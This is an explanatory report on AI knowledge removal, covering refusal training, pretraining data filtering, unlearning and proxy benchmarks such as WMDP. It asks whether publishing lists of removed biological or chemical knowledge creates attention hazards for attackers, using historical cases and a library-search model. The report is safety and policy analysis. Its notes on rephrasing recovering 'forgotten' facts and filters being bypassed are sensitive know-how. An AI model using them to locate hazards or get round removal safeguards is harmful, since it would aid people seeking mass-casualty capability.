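# Publishing what has been removed from AI models: do lists of dangerous knowledge guide attackers?

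## How knowledge is removed from AI models and what is published about it

Knowledge removal is any step meant to leave an AI model without certain knowledge. Developers and researchers remove knowledge for several reasons, including privacy and copyright. This report is concerned with removal for safety, which targets knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security that could help someone cause large-scale harm. People who remove such knowledge usually publish something about the work, if only so that others can judge whether it succeeded. But a description of what they removed also reveals, to some degree, what they thought was dangerous. How much it reveals depends on how the removal works and how detailed the description is.

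### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer has the model predict each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook well requires some knowledge of chemistry, so over trillions of tokens the weights come to encode much of what the text contains. This knowledge is not stored as a table of facts that an engineer could open and edit.

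A second stage, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic says that pretraining gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, its language capabilities, and that post-training aimed to make it a helpful assistant with certain values. Post-training seems to change little of what pretraining produced. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that post-training largely preserves the places where a model stores factual knowledge.

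### Refusal, filtering and unlearning

Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model during post-training to decline dangerous requests, does not count as knowledge removal because the model still holds the knowledge and has only learnt not to share it. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio describes testing several variants of OpenAI's newest flagship model, which had the same underlying weights but different safeguards switched on. The model was highly capable in biology, but an early variant, run without the separate programs that screen requests and answers, rarely refused one set of hazardous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one of them. The whole assessment took less than three weeks. Refusals can change this quickly because the developer does not have to remove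 the underlying knowledge.

Data filtering removes documents on a subject from the training data before the model learns from them. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) to score every document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They dropped the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The filtered model scored 30.8% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, compared with 33.7% for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general tests did not drop significantly. A stricter threshold removes more hazardous material,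 but one that is too strict also removes harmless documents, mostly on ordinary chemistry and biology.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering single tokens instead of whole documents removes as much unwanted ability with less loss of harmless ability, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Even precise filtering has limits. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that much scientific knowledge is useful to both vaccine makers and attackers, that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless documents, and that a user can give a filtered model the missing information. The effect also may not last. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues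 removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biological models. Performance on viral proteins fell while performance on other proteins largely held up, but the loss did not persist after further training.

Unlearning alters a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the offending text would be a clean way to do this, but it is expensive, so unlearning methods are meant to approximate the result. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) states the standard goal formally. If D is all the training data and D_u is the part to forget, the altered model should behave like a model trained only on the retain set, D_r = D \ D_u.

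Developers can rarely identify exactly which training data contains a piece of hazardous knowledge, because the same facts appear in so many places. Researchers therefore assemble a forget set, a collection of texts that represents the knowledge they want to remove. The method pushes the model away from what it learnt from such texts, while a second collection, used in practice as the retain set, preserves everything else. *ConceptGuard* (2026) gives the two usual tests of success, which are whether anyone can still extract the forgotten information and whether the model still performs well on the rest.

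Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, stress that the material to preserve includes every fact outside the target, a far larger set that nobody ever writes down in full. They conclude that the retain set defines the effective forget set, meaning that what a developer chooses to protect close to the target determines how much is removed. When removal fails, a model may still reveal the "forgotten" fact if someone rephrases the question, or it may lose harmless facts close to the target. *ConceptGuard* also warns that current methods may only obscure knowledge, and treats unlearning as a candidate solution rather than a settled one.

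In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members relied more on measures applied after deployment, such as monitoring, than on removing knowledge. Those measures are largely unavailable for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify the weights. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, and *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify an open release. This matters for publication because a developer who defends a release by saying that dangerous knowledge was removed invites questions about what was removed.

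### Proxy knowledge

People who remove dangerous knowledge from a model, or test whether it is gone, usually work with proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous but closely related. Using the dangerous knowledge itself would seem to require a collection of it, and publishing that collection would defeat the purpose of removing it.

The idea became standard with the WMDP benchmark, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, sort knowledge into three levels. General science should stay in the model. Knowledge that would directly enable an attack should not be in the model, but is too sensitive to put into a public test. The middle level is specialist knowledge that is a precursor to the directly dangerous kind, closely related to it, or a component of it. The benchmark tests this middle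 level, and researchers remove it expecting that the directly dangerous knowledge will be removed too.

Li and colleagues support that expectation with evidence that models with lower scores are less useful for malicious purposes. They do not treat a high score as proof of danger, since a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. The Frontier Model Forum, however, warns that models may regenerate removed knowledge from adjacent information that remains. Publishing proxies avoids publishing the most dangerous material, but a proxy is useful only because it is close to something dangerous, so a good set of proxies shows roughly where the dangerous knowledge is.

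### Four things that can point to a hazard

Published descriptions of removed knowledge vary in detail. They may name only a field, such as virology, or a subject within it (a particular line of research). They may also list items (individual organisms, methods or technical terms) or include content (the know-how itself). Four kinds of pointer to this knowledge differ in how detailed they are.

An itemised removal list would be a developer's statement of everything taken out of, or kept out of, a model. It need not include the content itself, but it would reveal subjects and probably items. It would also show that a well-informed developer considered each entry worth removing, which a search engine does not show. Such a list is harder to write than it sounds. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) observes that all unlearning methods require someone first to identify the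 knowledge and represent it as data, so developers who unlearn must hold some internal record of what they targeted. Filtering by classifier instead leaves a set of documents that scored above a threshold. Chen and colleagues found that their most accurate classifier in preliminary tests, a large model working from a written description of harmful content, did not help when they added it to the filter. They suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. If so, a developer could filter quite well and still be unable to list each item that was removed.

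A benchmark's topic list reveals subjects, and its questions reveal specific items within them. If the correct answers are marked, the questions also reveal a little content, though only of the proxy kind. Li and colleagues write that not all areas of dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses) can be publicly listed, so they deliberately left some out of their benchmark. Refusal benchmarks can also reveal which subjects are considered dangerous. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts in three tiers, ranging from topics that SecureBio thinks everyone should have access to, up to a narrow group that it thinks developers should restrict. Nobody removed anything from a model to make that benchmark, but it uses the same ranking of subjects by danger that a removal list would contain.

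Many filters begin with a list of words that mark a document as suspect. These terms come without instructions, but they are specific, and anyone can type them into a search engine. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a language model to extract their terms from a forget set. Chen and colleagues also compiled a list of hazardous names, which they mention in their post but do not reproduce. The list was the most revealing part of their filter, but adding it to the trained classifier brought no consistent improvement in their experiment.

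Removal traces are measurable signs, in a model's answers or internal activity, that something was removed. Unlike the other pointers, they come with the model without anyone deciding to publish them. For instance, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text but not on harmless text, and researchers can try to measure that disturbance. A trace could at most indicate the subject of the removed knowledge, without revealing the knowledge itself.

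### What developers, laws and standards provide for

Developers have mostly named only the field of knowledge they removed. O'Brien and colleagues looked at frontier developers who had publicly mentioned filtering for harmful content and found that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how, or how much. For its open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025, OpenAI named "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" as the main target and said that it had reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), reports that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half, which is one of the few amounts published. For GPT-5, a closed model, OpenAI mentioned "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce potential risks, and was specific about personal information and sexual content but not about weapons.

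The nearest thing to an industry standard is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which covers safety tests rather than removal as such. Under these tiers, developers may publish the scientific domain of a test and mention a sub-domain such as virology, but should keep private the specific data used to improve a model's performance on biology tests. A footnote says developers "may wish to publicly disclose" that they excluded certain training data, such as virology data. The Forum therefore treats naming the excluded field as acceptable but optional, and does not endorse more detailed disclosure. Its *Publications* page, with entries up to July 2026, lists no later brief that replaces these tiers.

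The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a heading on removal, which calls for a general description of the measures taken. The heading covers only content that is illegal under Union law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, so it excludes most of virology. Mondaq's *European Commission's AI Code of Practice and Training Data Summary Template*, apparently discussing an earlier draft, has providers "describing the content deemed unwanted". The final template does not include that wording, which might have led to something like a removal list.

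*California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. The copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, does not require them to list the knowledge they remove from models. Developers may redact the published documents for reasons that include public safety, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

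None of these texts calls for a full removal list, and no developer appears to have published one. Because the full list is still a proposal, any evidence about its effects has to come from the benchmark topic lists, filter terms and removal traces that already exist, or from other fields that have had to decide how much to say about a secret.

### Marginal risk

It would be too easy to show that a published list names dangerous subjects. So do textbooks. The useful measure is marginal risk, the risk that a publication adds to what an attacker could already find or do:

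marginal risk = risk of harm with the publication − risk of harm without it

Several of the same documents compare what a model or publication would add with what is already available. The California statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information in a model's output that people could already get, in much the same form, without a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that, before releasing the model weights, the company asked whether the release would significantly advance the frontier of biological capability. Li and colleagues defended including some subjects in their benchmark by arguing that a low-skilled person could easily find the same knowledge online.

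The argument is sound but incomplete, because some "already public" facts are easier to find than others. A fact in an obscure journal becomes much easier to find once it is also on a short list of facts that experts have marked as dangerous, and that label gives people a reason to look for it.

The answer also depends on the reader. A working virologist learns nothing from the word "virology". A person with no training may learn a technical term from a filter list without knowing what to do with it. The reader to worry about is somewhere in between, with enough skill to act on a subject but no prior reason to single it out. Other readers are interested in the model itself, and a removal list would show them where its knowledge stops. The question for each kind of publication is therefore which readers learn something new from it and what they can do with that knowledge.

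## Attention hazards: can naming a danger cause harm?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm" (*Information Hazards*, 2011). He does not try to judge how common or serious such hazards are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

Three of Bostrom's categories matter for removal lists, and all three can be illustrated with burglary. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the code for one house's alarm. In an idea hazard, a general thought is enough, for instance that people who post holiday photographs while they are away have left their houses empty. In an attention hazard, the danger comes from drawing attention to details or ideas that are already available. Suppose a neighbourhood newsletter uses only public posts to compile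 the addresses of twelve houses whose owners are away in August. A burglar could have found every address himself, but he no longer has to search for them. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task", and anyone who singles out the most promising ways shortens that task. He adds that the better defenders become at concentrating on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

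A removal list without know-how would be mainly an attention hazard, if it were a hazard at all. The argument against publishing one has four premises:

1. Some would-be attackers do not know where to look.
2. They would learn it from the list.
3. They could act on what they learnt.
4. The added harm would outweigh the benefit of publishing.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. But the harm could be very large, so someone might reasonably worry about the list even if the first three premises held for only a handful of readers.

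### Some attackers do not know where to look

Many biosecurity experts doubt that attackers need others to point out dangers to them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked a group of biosecurity experts how to manage information hazards and published eleven replies, without names, in *Anonymous answers*. One expert argues that an adversary who can exploit advances in biotechnology can probably also read the scientific literature, so mentioning a theoretical possibility gives no competent person a new idea.

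A government laboratory may plausibly know of a danger already, but not every attacker has such a laboratory. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that the harm from sharing an easily discovered hazard depends on who the attackers are. Sharing it does little harm if they are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably know it already. But if they are numerous and unsophisticated, many of them would never reach even an easy insight on their own. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish add in *Bioinfohazards* that biosecurity researchers probably far outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated, so they are likely to have ideas that the attackers would not.

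People can also take a long time to think of ideas that look obvious afterwards. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), written for people on an introductory course, gives the example of natural selection. Darwin thought of it about 20 years before Wallace did, and when Thomas Henry Huxley heard it, he called himself extremely stupid for not having thought of it.

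On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. He said al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were simple to produce.

The message was published in "Inside al-Qaeda's Hard Drive", an article by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison in *The Atlantic* of September 2004. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes a long extract from it. Cullison had bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100. According to ArtsJournal's (2004) summary of his article, someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell in November 2001. The desktop, which al-Zawahiri had used more than anyone else, held nearly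 a thousand text documents. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* repeated the *Journal*'s statement that American officials had confirmed the files were authentic.

The message is good evidence that the mechanism Bostrom describes has operated at least once, because al-Zawahiri was in a position to know and was writing privately to a colleague. But the message is much weaker evidence about what al-Qaeda would have done otherwise. Pita and Gunaratna note that the group already had a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and that bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, attributed the group's interest instead to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which no policy on scientific publication could have kept quiet.

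It is also unclear which warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, then the US defence secretary. Cohen held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of a biological agent would kill half of Washington. If they are right, al-Qaeda was attracted by a claim that a whole class of weapons was cheap and devastating. A removal list would contain no such claim, and nearly all its readers would already have heard of biological weapons.

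Finally, the message is public only because a looter sold a computer. There is no similar record of groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them, so we cannot estimate from this message how often warnings inspire attackers.

Lewis and colleagues mention an older case that is closer to a removal list. When Western powers publicly renounced biological warfare in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that they thought the weapons useful and started its own programme. The renunciation was persuasive because it came from governments in a position to judge, and a developer's removal list would carry similar authority. However, Japan was a state with the resources to act on what it inferred.

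### They would learn it from the list

A short list of dangerous subjects makes them easier to find, even though textbooks already name them.

Suppose a library has 10,000 books, and the librarians have banned 20 but left them on the shelves. A reader who wants any one of the banned books cannot recognise them from the outside, so he opens books at random. If K of N books are banned, he must open an average of (N + 1)/(K + 1) books to find a banned one. Here that is 10,001/21, or about 476 books. At an hour per book, the search takes roughly twelve working weeks, compared with one hour if the librarians publish their list.

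The gain depends on how precise the list is and on what the reader could already consult:

| What the reader has | Books to consider | Average number opened |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 10,000 | 476 |
| The name of the section that holds all 20 | 1,000 | 48 |
| The 20 titles mixed with 380 harmless ones | 400 | 19 |
| An older public bibliography of 40 titles, including the 20 | 40 | 2 |
| The exact list | 20 | 1 |

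Naming only the section, as when a developer names only a field such as virology, shortens the search tenfold. A careless list with 19 harmless titles for every banned one still shortens it by a factor of 25, so the harmless material that filters also remove would only partly hide the dangerous material. But for a reader who already has the bibliography, the exact list saves opening just one book, so publishing it adds almost no risk in that case.

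The US government publishes a list of the pathogens and toxins it controls most strictly, and the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinate export controls, publishes another. Bakerlee and Alexanian count both among the things that newcomers to biosecurity can safely discuss. A removal list that repeated those entries would give attackers very little new information, but one that went into more detail, or covered subjects that no government has listed, could give them a good deal. In the same guidance, Bakerlee and Alexanian are content for people to say that some companies making DNA to order do not screen their orders properly, but they regard a list of those companies as an information hazard. People can point out the problem without naming the companies, and a list of names would save a criminal from having to test each one.

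The Index of Forbidden Books was the Catholic Church's list of works that Catholics were not allowed to read. Thomas James, who ran the Bodleian Library in Protestant Oxford, used it as a bibliography because he reasoned that works important enough to condemn were important enough to read, according to a review in Reading Religion of a history of the Index. He held the post from 1600 to 1620, according to Bodleian Libraries' *Thomas James, Bodley's Librarian 1600-1620*. In 1627 he published his own edition, the *Index generalis librorum prohibitorum à pontificiis*, whose Latin title describes it as intended for the Bodleian and its curators.

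The same catalogue had the opposite effect in Italy, where, according to Reading Religion, members of the book trade threatened to rebel because they could not obtain or sell the listed titles. The Index worked as a ban only where the Church could enforce it, and elsewhere it served as a reading list. An AI developer is closer to the Church's position where it could not enforce the ban, since the developer controls what its own model learns but not what is in the world's libraries.

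James's case also shows the limits of such a list. Reading Religion remarks that the Church suppressed Ovid but overlooked a great deal of other erotic poetry, so anyone relying on the Index would have missed those works too. James was also unusually well equipped to use the list, since he could read the books, buy them and keep them in a library. The Spectator's *The Index of Prohibited Books makes a fine reading list* reports that by the 17th century most texts were available, most of the time, to people with enough time and money. The main difficulty left was choosing among them, and the Index helped readers do that.

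### They could act on what they learnt

Suppose instead that the banned books are in a language the reader does not know, and that learning to use one takes 10,000 hours. The list cuts his total effort from 10,476 hours to 10,001, a saving of less than 5%. If learning to use the book takes only 100 hours, the list cuts the total from 576 hours to 101, a saving of more than 80%. The list saves 475 hours of searching in both cases, but that is a large share of the total only when searching was most of the work.

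In biology, searching is usually a small part of the work. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours says virologists need decades of specialised training to learn to handle a single family of viruses. Lewis and colleagues also describe tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists rarely write down, as a possible barrier to misuse.

Al-Qaeda's later history fits this. Al-Zawahiri and Atif began their programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a microbiologist, but according to Pita and Gunaratna he failed to obtain the materials he was sent for and complained of a lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon his laboratory after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001. However, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls the project sophisticated and stresses that al-Zawahiri ran it personally.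 An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had first estimated. Still, the warnings had given al-Qaeda a goal without the means to achieve it, and no biological attack came of the programme.

This is a problem for the whole argument, which needs attackers who don't already know of the danger (the first premise) but have the skill to act on it (the third). The expert who said that competent adversaries read the literature also said that people without the skills would find it very hard to do anything with a new idea. If every potential attacker belonged to one of those two groups, the list would be harmless.

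They do not quite cover everyone, because a leader who wants to do harm but knows no biology can find a subject on a list and then hire someone who knows how to work on it. Al-Zawahiri planned to do this, and in the same message he told Atif that looking for a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. He also passed on references he had found in the book, much as James used a bibliography. His plan failed at the hiring stage, but a richer or luckier group might have got further.

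The third premise may also become truer over time. Lewis and colleagues advise judging information by its likely future hazard as well as its present one, since a technique may soon become much cheaper. In the library, a nearly useless list becomes valuable if the learning time falls from 10,000 hours to 100, and a developer cannot then withdraw a list it has published. AI models that teach laboratory skills well would also shorten the learning time, so the progress that leads developers to remove knowledge could make a list of what they removed more useful.

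### The added harm outweighs the benefit

Even if a few readers could use the list, publishing it might do more good than harm. Lewis and colleagues argue that it is too simple to treat this as a choice between openness, which helps science, and secrecy, which protects the public. The same biological finding often helps both doctors and attackers, so information does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous. The danger also depends on who has the information, since a hostile state may be able to do harm with a fact that a lone terrorist cannot use. Secrecy can also make people less safe.

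In 2013, researchers reported a toxin as a new type but withheld its genetic sequence because no known antitoxin seemed to work against it. As a result, fewer groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples of the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. Withholding the sequence had protected people from a danger that was smaller than it looked, and had made that mistake harder to discover.

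Attempts at secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public quarrel over whether to release something reveals to attackers which approaches the experts consider especially dangerous. A developer who publishes a list and then withdraws it under criticism would probably draw more attention to its contents than one who left it up.

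Lewis and colleagues propose disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones, rather than choosing a point between openness and secrecy. Under this approach, anyone publishing a removal list has to ask not only whether it would be useful to honest readers, but also whether those readers need all of it and whether they could get it without everyone else getting it too.

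Bakerlee and Alexanian estimate how much disclosure could increase risk. They imagine a novel weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that will become widely known in ten years if nobody mentions it before then. Publishing it today would increase the world's exposure from 20 years to 30. If risk grows in proportion to exposure, the design's contribution rises by half, and they conclude that publication could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

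That last figure needs correcting, because the 5% is a share of the total risk. The increase is therefore 2.5% of the total, whatever the total is. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, publication would raise it to 10.25%. That would still be a terrible effect for a single publication to have, but the example concerns an idea that nobody has yet had. Most entries on a removal list would be subjects that people have already written about, so the list would not bring their discovery forward by ten years. It would make them easier to pick out, which would help most readers much less.

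Bakerlee and Alexanian also doubt that knowing about specific threats brings much benefit. Defenders can often patch a software flaw once they know about it, but a biological weakness may be very hard to fix, and broad defences such as cleaner indoor air or better protective equipment are worth having whatever the threat. This is a good argument against brainstorming new weapons, but it has less force against removal lists, whose main users would be trying to find out what a model knows. Cleaner air does not help them with that. Bakerlee and Alexanian concede that caution about information hazards is "awful" for shared understanding, but defend it as the best default for beginners.

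More experienced people disagree about whether the field is too cautious or not cautious enough. The most cautious of those who spoke to 80,000 Hours worries specifically about attention hazards. This expert notes that in the early 1940s, the fact that an atomic bomb was possible was among the most closely guarded secrets. The same expert would speak publicly about biological threats only if there were no other way to reach the intended audience. Another expert is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a second one explaining how to misuse it.

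Several others think secrecy is currently the bigger problem. One found it hard even to learn what problem the field was trying to solve when they entered it. Another says that a few people have gained great influence by controlling sensitive information, and that they make too many mistakes in the reasoning others can check to deserve such trust. A third thinks exciting stories about homemade superweapons inspire attackers far more than an honest account of the cost and difficulty would. If that is right, naming a subject is less dangerous than the dramatic language often used to describe it.

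The same expert describes an existing list of hazards that officials partly withhold. Companies that make DNA to order have to judge whether a requested sequence is dangerous, and they can ask the government for help. The government gives them some of the sequences it considers dangerous but withholds others for fear of spreading them, so the companies may not recognise a dangerous order. This is a strong argument for giving the companies the full list, but not for publishing it, since they are easy to identify and contact.

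These eleven replies are not a survey, and 80,000 Hours asked about biosecurity in general, without mentioning lists of what developers remove from AI models. One expert suggests that the disagreement may come from different beliefs about how many people want to cause mass harm and how hard they will try. Someone who believes that few people want to, or that those who do will not try very hard, will find most of the concern overblown. The expert admits to having no good numbers to show who is right.

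## Benchmarks and filter lists: what their authors published and withheld

Two groups of researchers have had to decide what to publish and what to withhold. Li and colleagues released the WMDP benchmark in 2024, and O'Brien and colleagues released filtered models in 2025, along with part of the word list they had used for filtering. Both publications come close to being full removal lists, and both groups described some of what they withheld.

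### How WMDP's authors chose what to publish

Before WMDP, governments and AI companies had tests for hazardous knowledge, but they kept most of the details private, and each test covered only a few ways of causing harm. Researchers elsewhere had no common way to tell whether a removal method worked. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on WMDP, a public test. Academics and technical consultants drew up threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take, and then wrote questions that might come up during those steps. The final version has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on computer security.

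Although the questions covered only proxy knowledge, Li and colleagues checked them in three stages. First, the team immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those fields. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the benchmark against American export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

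In biology, the team withheld 122 questions as too sensitive, about one in eleven of the published and withheld biology questions combined, although the writers had set out to produce only proxies. So even specialists could not reliably tell in advance whether a question would be too sensitive to publish, and some sensitive questions may have got through. If three reviewers each independently missed a sensitive question half the time, all three would miss one in eight, so if they caught 122, about 17 more would be in the public set. If each reviewer missed only one in five, the expected number would fall to about one. But reviewers with similar training probably share some blind spots, so they would catch fewer sensitive questions than this arithmetic assumes.

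Li and colleagues left some areas of biology out of the benchmark altogether, which reflects a concern about attention hazards in the strict sense, where even naming an area could draw attention to it. They mostly do not say which areas these are. For one stage of a biological attack, however, they say they included only historical cases, to avoid releasing sensitive information. This is in effect a removal list with one entry, but the entry is so broad and obvious that it hardly narrows anyone's search.

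They disclosed more about computer security. In an appendix, they published the roughly twenty search terms they used to collect the forget set for that field, and the instructions they gave a language model for sorting the results. They also used keywords to collect biology papers, but did not publish those keywords.

When Li and colleagues first announced the benchmark, it had 4,157 questions, 489 more than the final version. Whatever their reason for removing questions, anyone who had downloaded the first version could keep it, so researchers can effectively withhold questions from a public benchmark only before they first release it.

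### The test on the private questions

Li and colleagues used the 122 withheld questions to test whether the public questions were good proxies for them. They compared the scores of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the public and withheld biology questions before and after applying their unlearning method, with the papers behind the public benchmark as the forget set. On the public questions, the model's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Its scores on the withheld questions were similar to its public scores both before and after unlearning.

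Because the two scores fell together, researchers who have never seen the private questions can develop a removal method on public material and have some reason to expect it to work on both sets. This is the best argument for publishing proxies, because the more dangerous questions can stay private without halting research. If the private score had stayed above 60%, researchers with only the public questions would have passed a model that still held the knowledge they most wanted to remove, and they would have had a strong case for seeing the private questions too.

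The evidence is thin, however. With 122 questions, the margin of error on each private score is about eight percentage points either way, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. The private questions came out of the same writing process as the public ones, and the comparison covers only one model and one removal method. That method also lowered the model's score on ordinary virology to about chance, and anything that removes ordinary virology will probably remove most specialised virology too.

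The test also does not measure what a human reader could learn from the proxies. A model can lose the public and private knowledge together even if nobody could work out the private knowledge from the public. Similarly, a man who forgets all his Latin can no longer follow a banned Latin book or a harmless one, but teaching someone else Latin does not tell them what the banned book says.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

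O'Brien and colleagues wanted to filter out documents containing the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They could not use WMDP's word list, because Li and colleagues had not shared it or said which paper each question came from.

They built their own list instead. They ran 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set through Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The researchers then prompted the same model to classify whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the forget set rather than in a collection of general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms. The strongest version of the filter removed every document that contained two or more of them, while weaker versions passed those documents to a trained classifier for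 a second check.

The paper prints a random sample of 100 of the terms, which gives readers an idea of the list without directing them to its most worrying entries. Many are mundane terms for laboratory supplies, parts of the immune system or common research techniques. Even the full list would be a poor guide to danger. A language model chose the entries, so they lack the authority of an expert's judgement. In a test that included ordinary web text, fewer than half of the documents the list flagged contained proxy knowledge. Because the list was so broad, it worked well as a first filter, catching 98% of the documents it was meant to catch.

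O'Brien and colleagues released their code and 18 models, some filtered and some not. They withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", apparently the documents that the filters removed, "in an abundance of caution". Most of those documents came from public web pages, so they mainly kept private which documents the filters had picked out.

Withholding the removed documents was an easy precaution against a fairly small risk. The strongest filter removed about 34.5 million of 410 million web documents, so someone who searched only those would have about a twelfth as much to read. That is roughly as much help as the name of a section gave in the library example. The most selective filter removed 0.94%. If it missed nothing important, searching only what it removed would shorten the search about a hundredfold, but nearly four million documents would still be left.

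O'Brien and colleagues explain that they could be "relatively transparent" because they were working with proxy knowledge and not with anything unsafe in itself. In effect they relied on the review that Li and colleagues had already carried out. The two sets of decisions compare as follows:

| Level of detail | Li and colleagues (WMDP) | O'Brien and colleagues (Deep Ignorance) |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Biology, chemistry and computer security | Biology |
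| Subjects | Published, with the number of questions on each; some areas of biology left out | The same biology subjects as WMDP |
| Questions | 3,668 published; 122 on biology withheld | Reused WMDP's public questions |
| Search or filter terms | Printed for computer security; withheld for biology | 100 of 6,178 printed |
| Documents | Biology forget set available on registration | Removed documents withheld |
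| Link from question to source paper | Withheld | Not available to them |
| Models and code | Released | Released |

The link between questions and papers would probably have helped an attacker more than anything else Li and colleagues withheld from the biology material, apart from the 122 questions. With it, a reader could go straight from a fact that experts thought worth testing to the paper that explains it, rather than search through the 24,453 specialist papers in the forget set. The word list was less worth protecting, because by the following year O'Brien and colleagues had produced one that served much the same purpose and described in detail how they did it.

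### Harmless stand-ins and unpublished questions

Researchers can avoid most of these decisions by removing something harmless. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to stop models from learning medicine while leaving neighbouring subjects such as biology intact. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two public sets of medical exam questions, which nobody needs to hide.

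Rathi and Radford say they chose medicine because small models could learn it, and they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities. Although secrecy was not their reason, the choice also let them define their target openly without pointing readers to a weapon.

Medicine is an imperfect stand-in because it has an enormous literature, whereas a hazardous speciality may have only a few thousand papers. A filter that works on medicine may not work on the speciality. Li and colleagues offered their own stand-ins, releasing forget sets on economics, law and physics made from openly licensed textbooks. Researchers can develop a removal method with material like this, but someone still has to check the finished method on knowledge closer to the real target.

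Test authors can also limit the questions themselves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and experimental troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The report gives a new language model's scores on this test and on a second one, about human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Readers don't need the pathogens' names to learn how the experts chose them or how well the model did.

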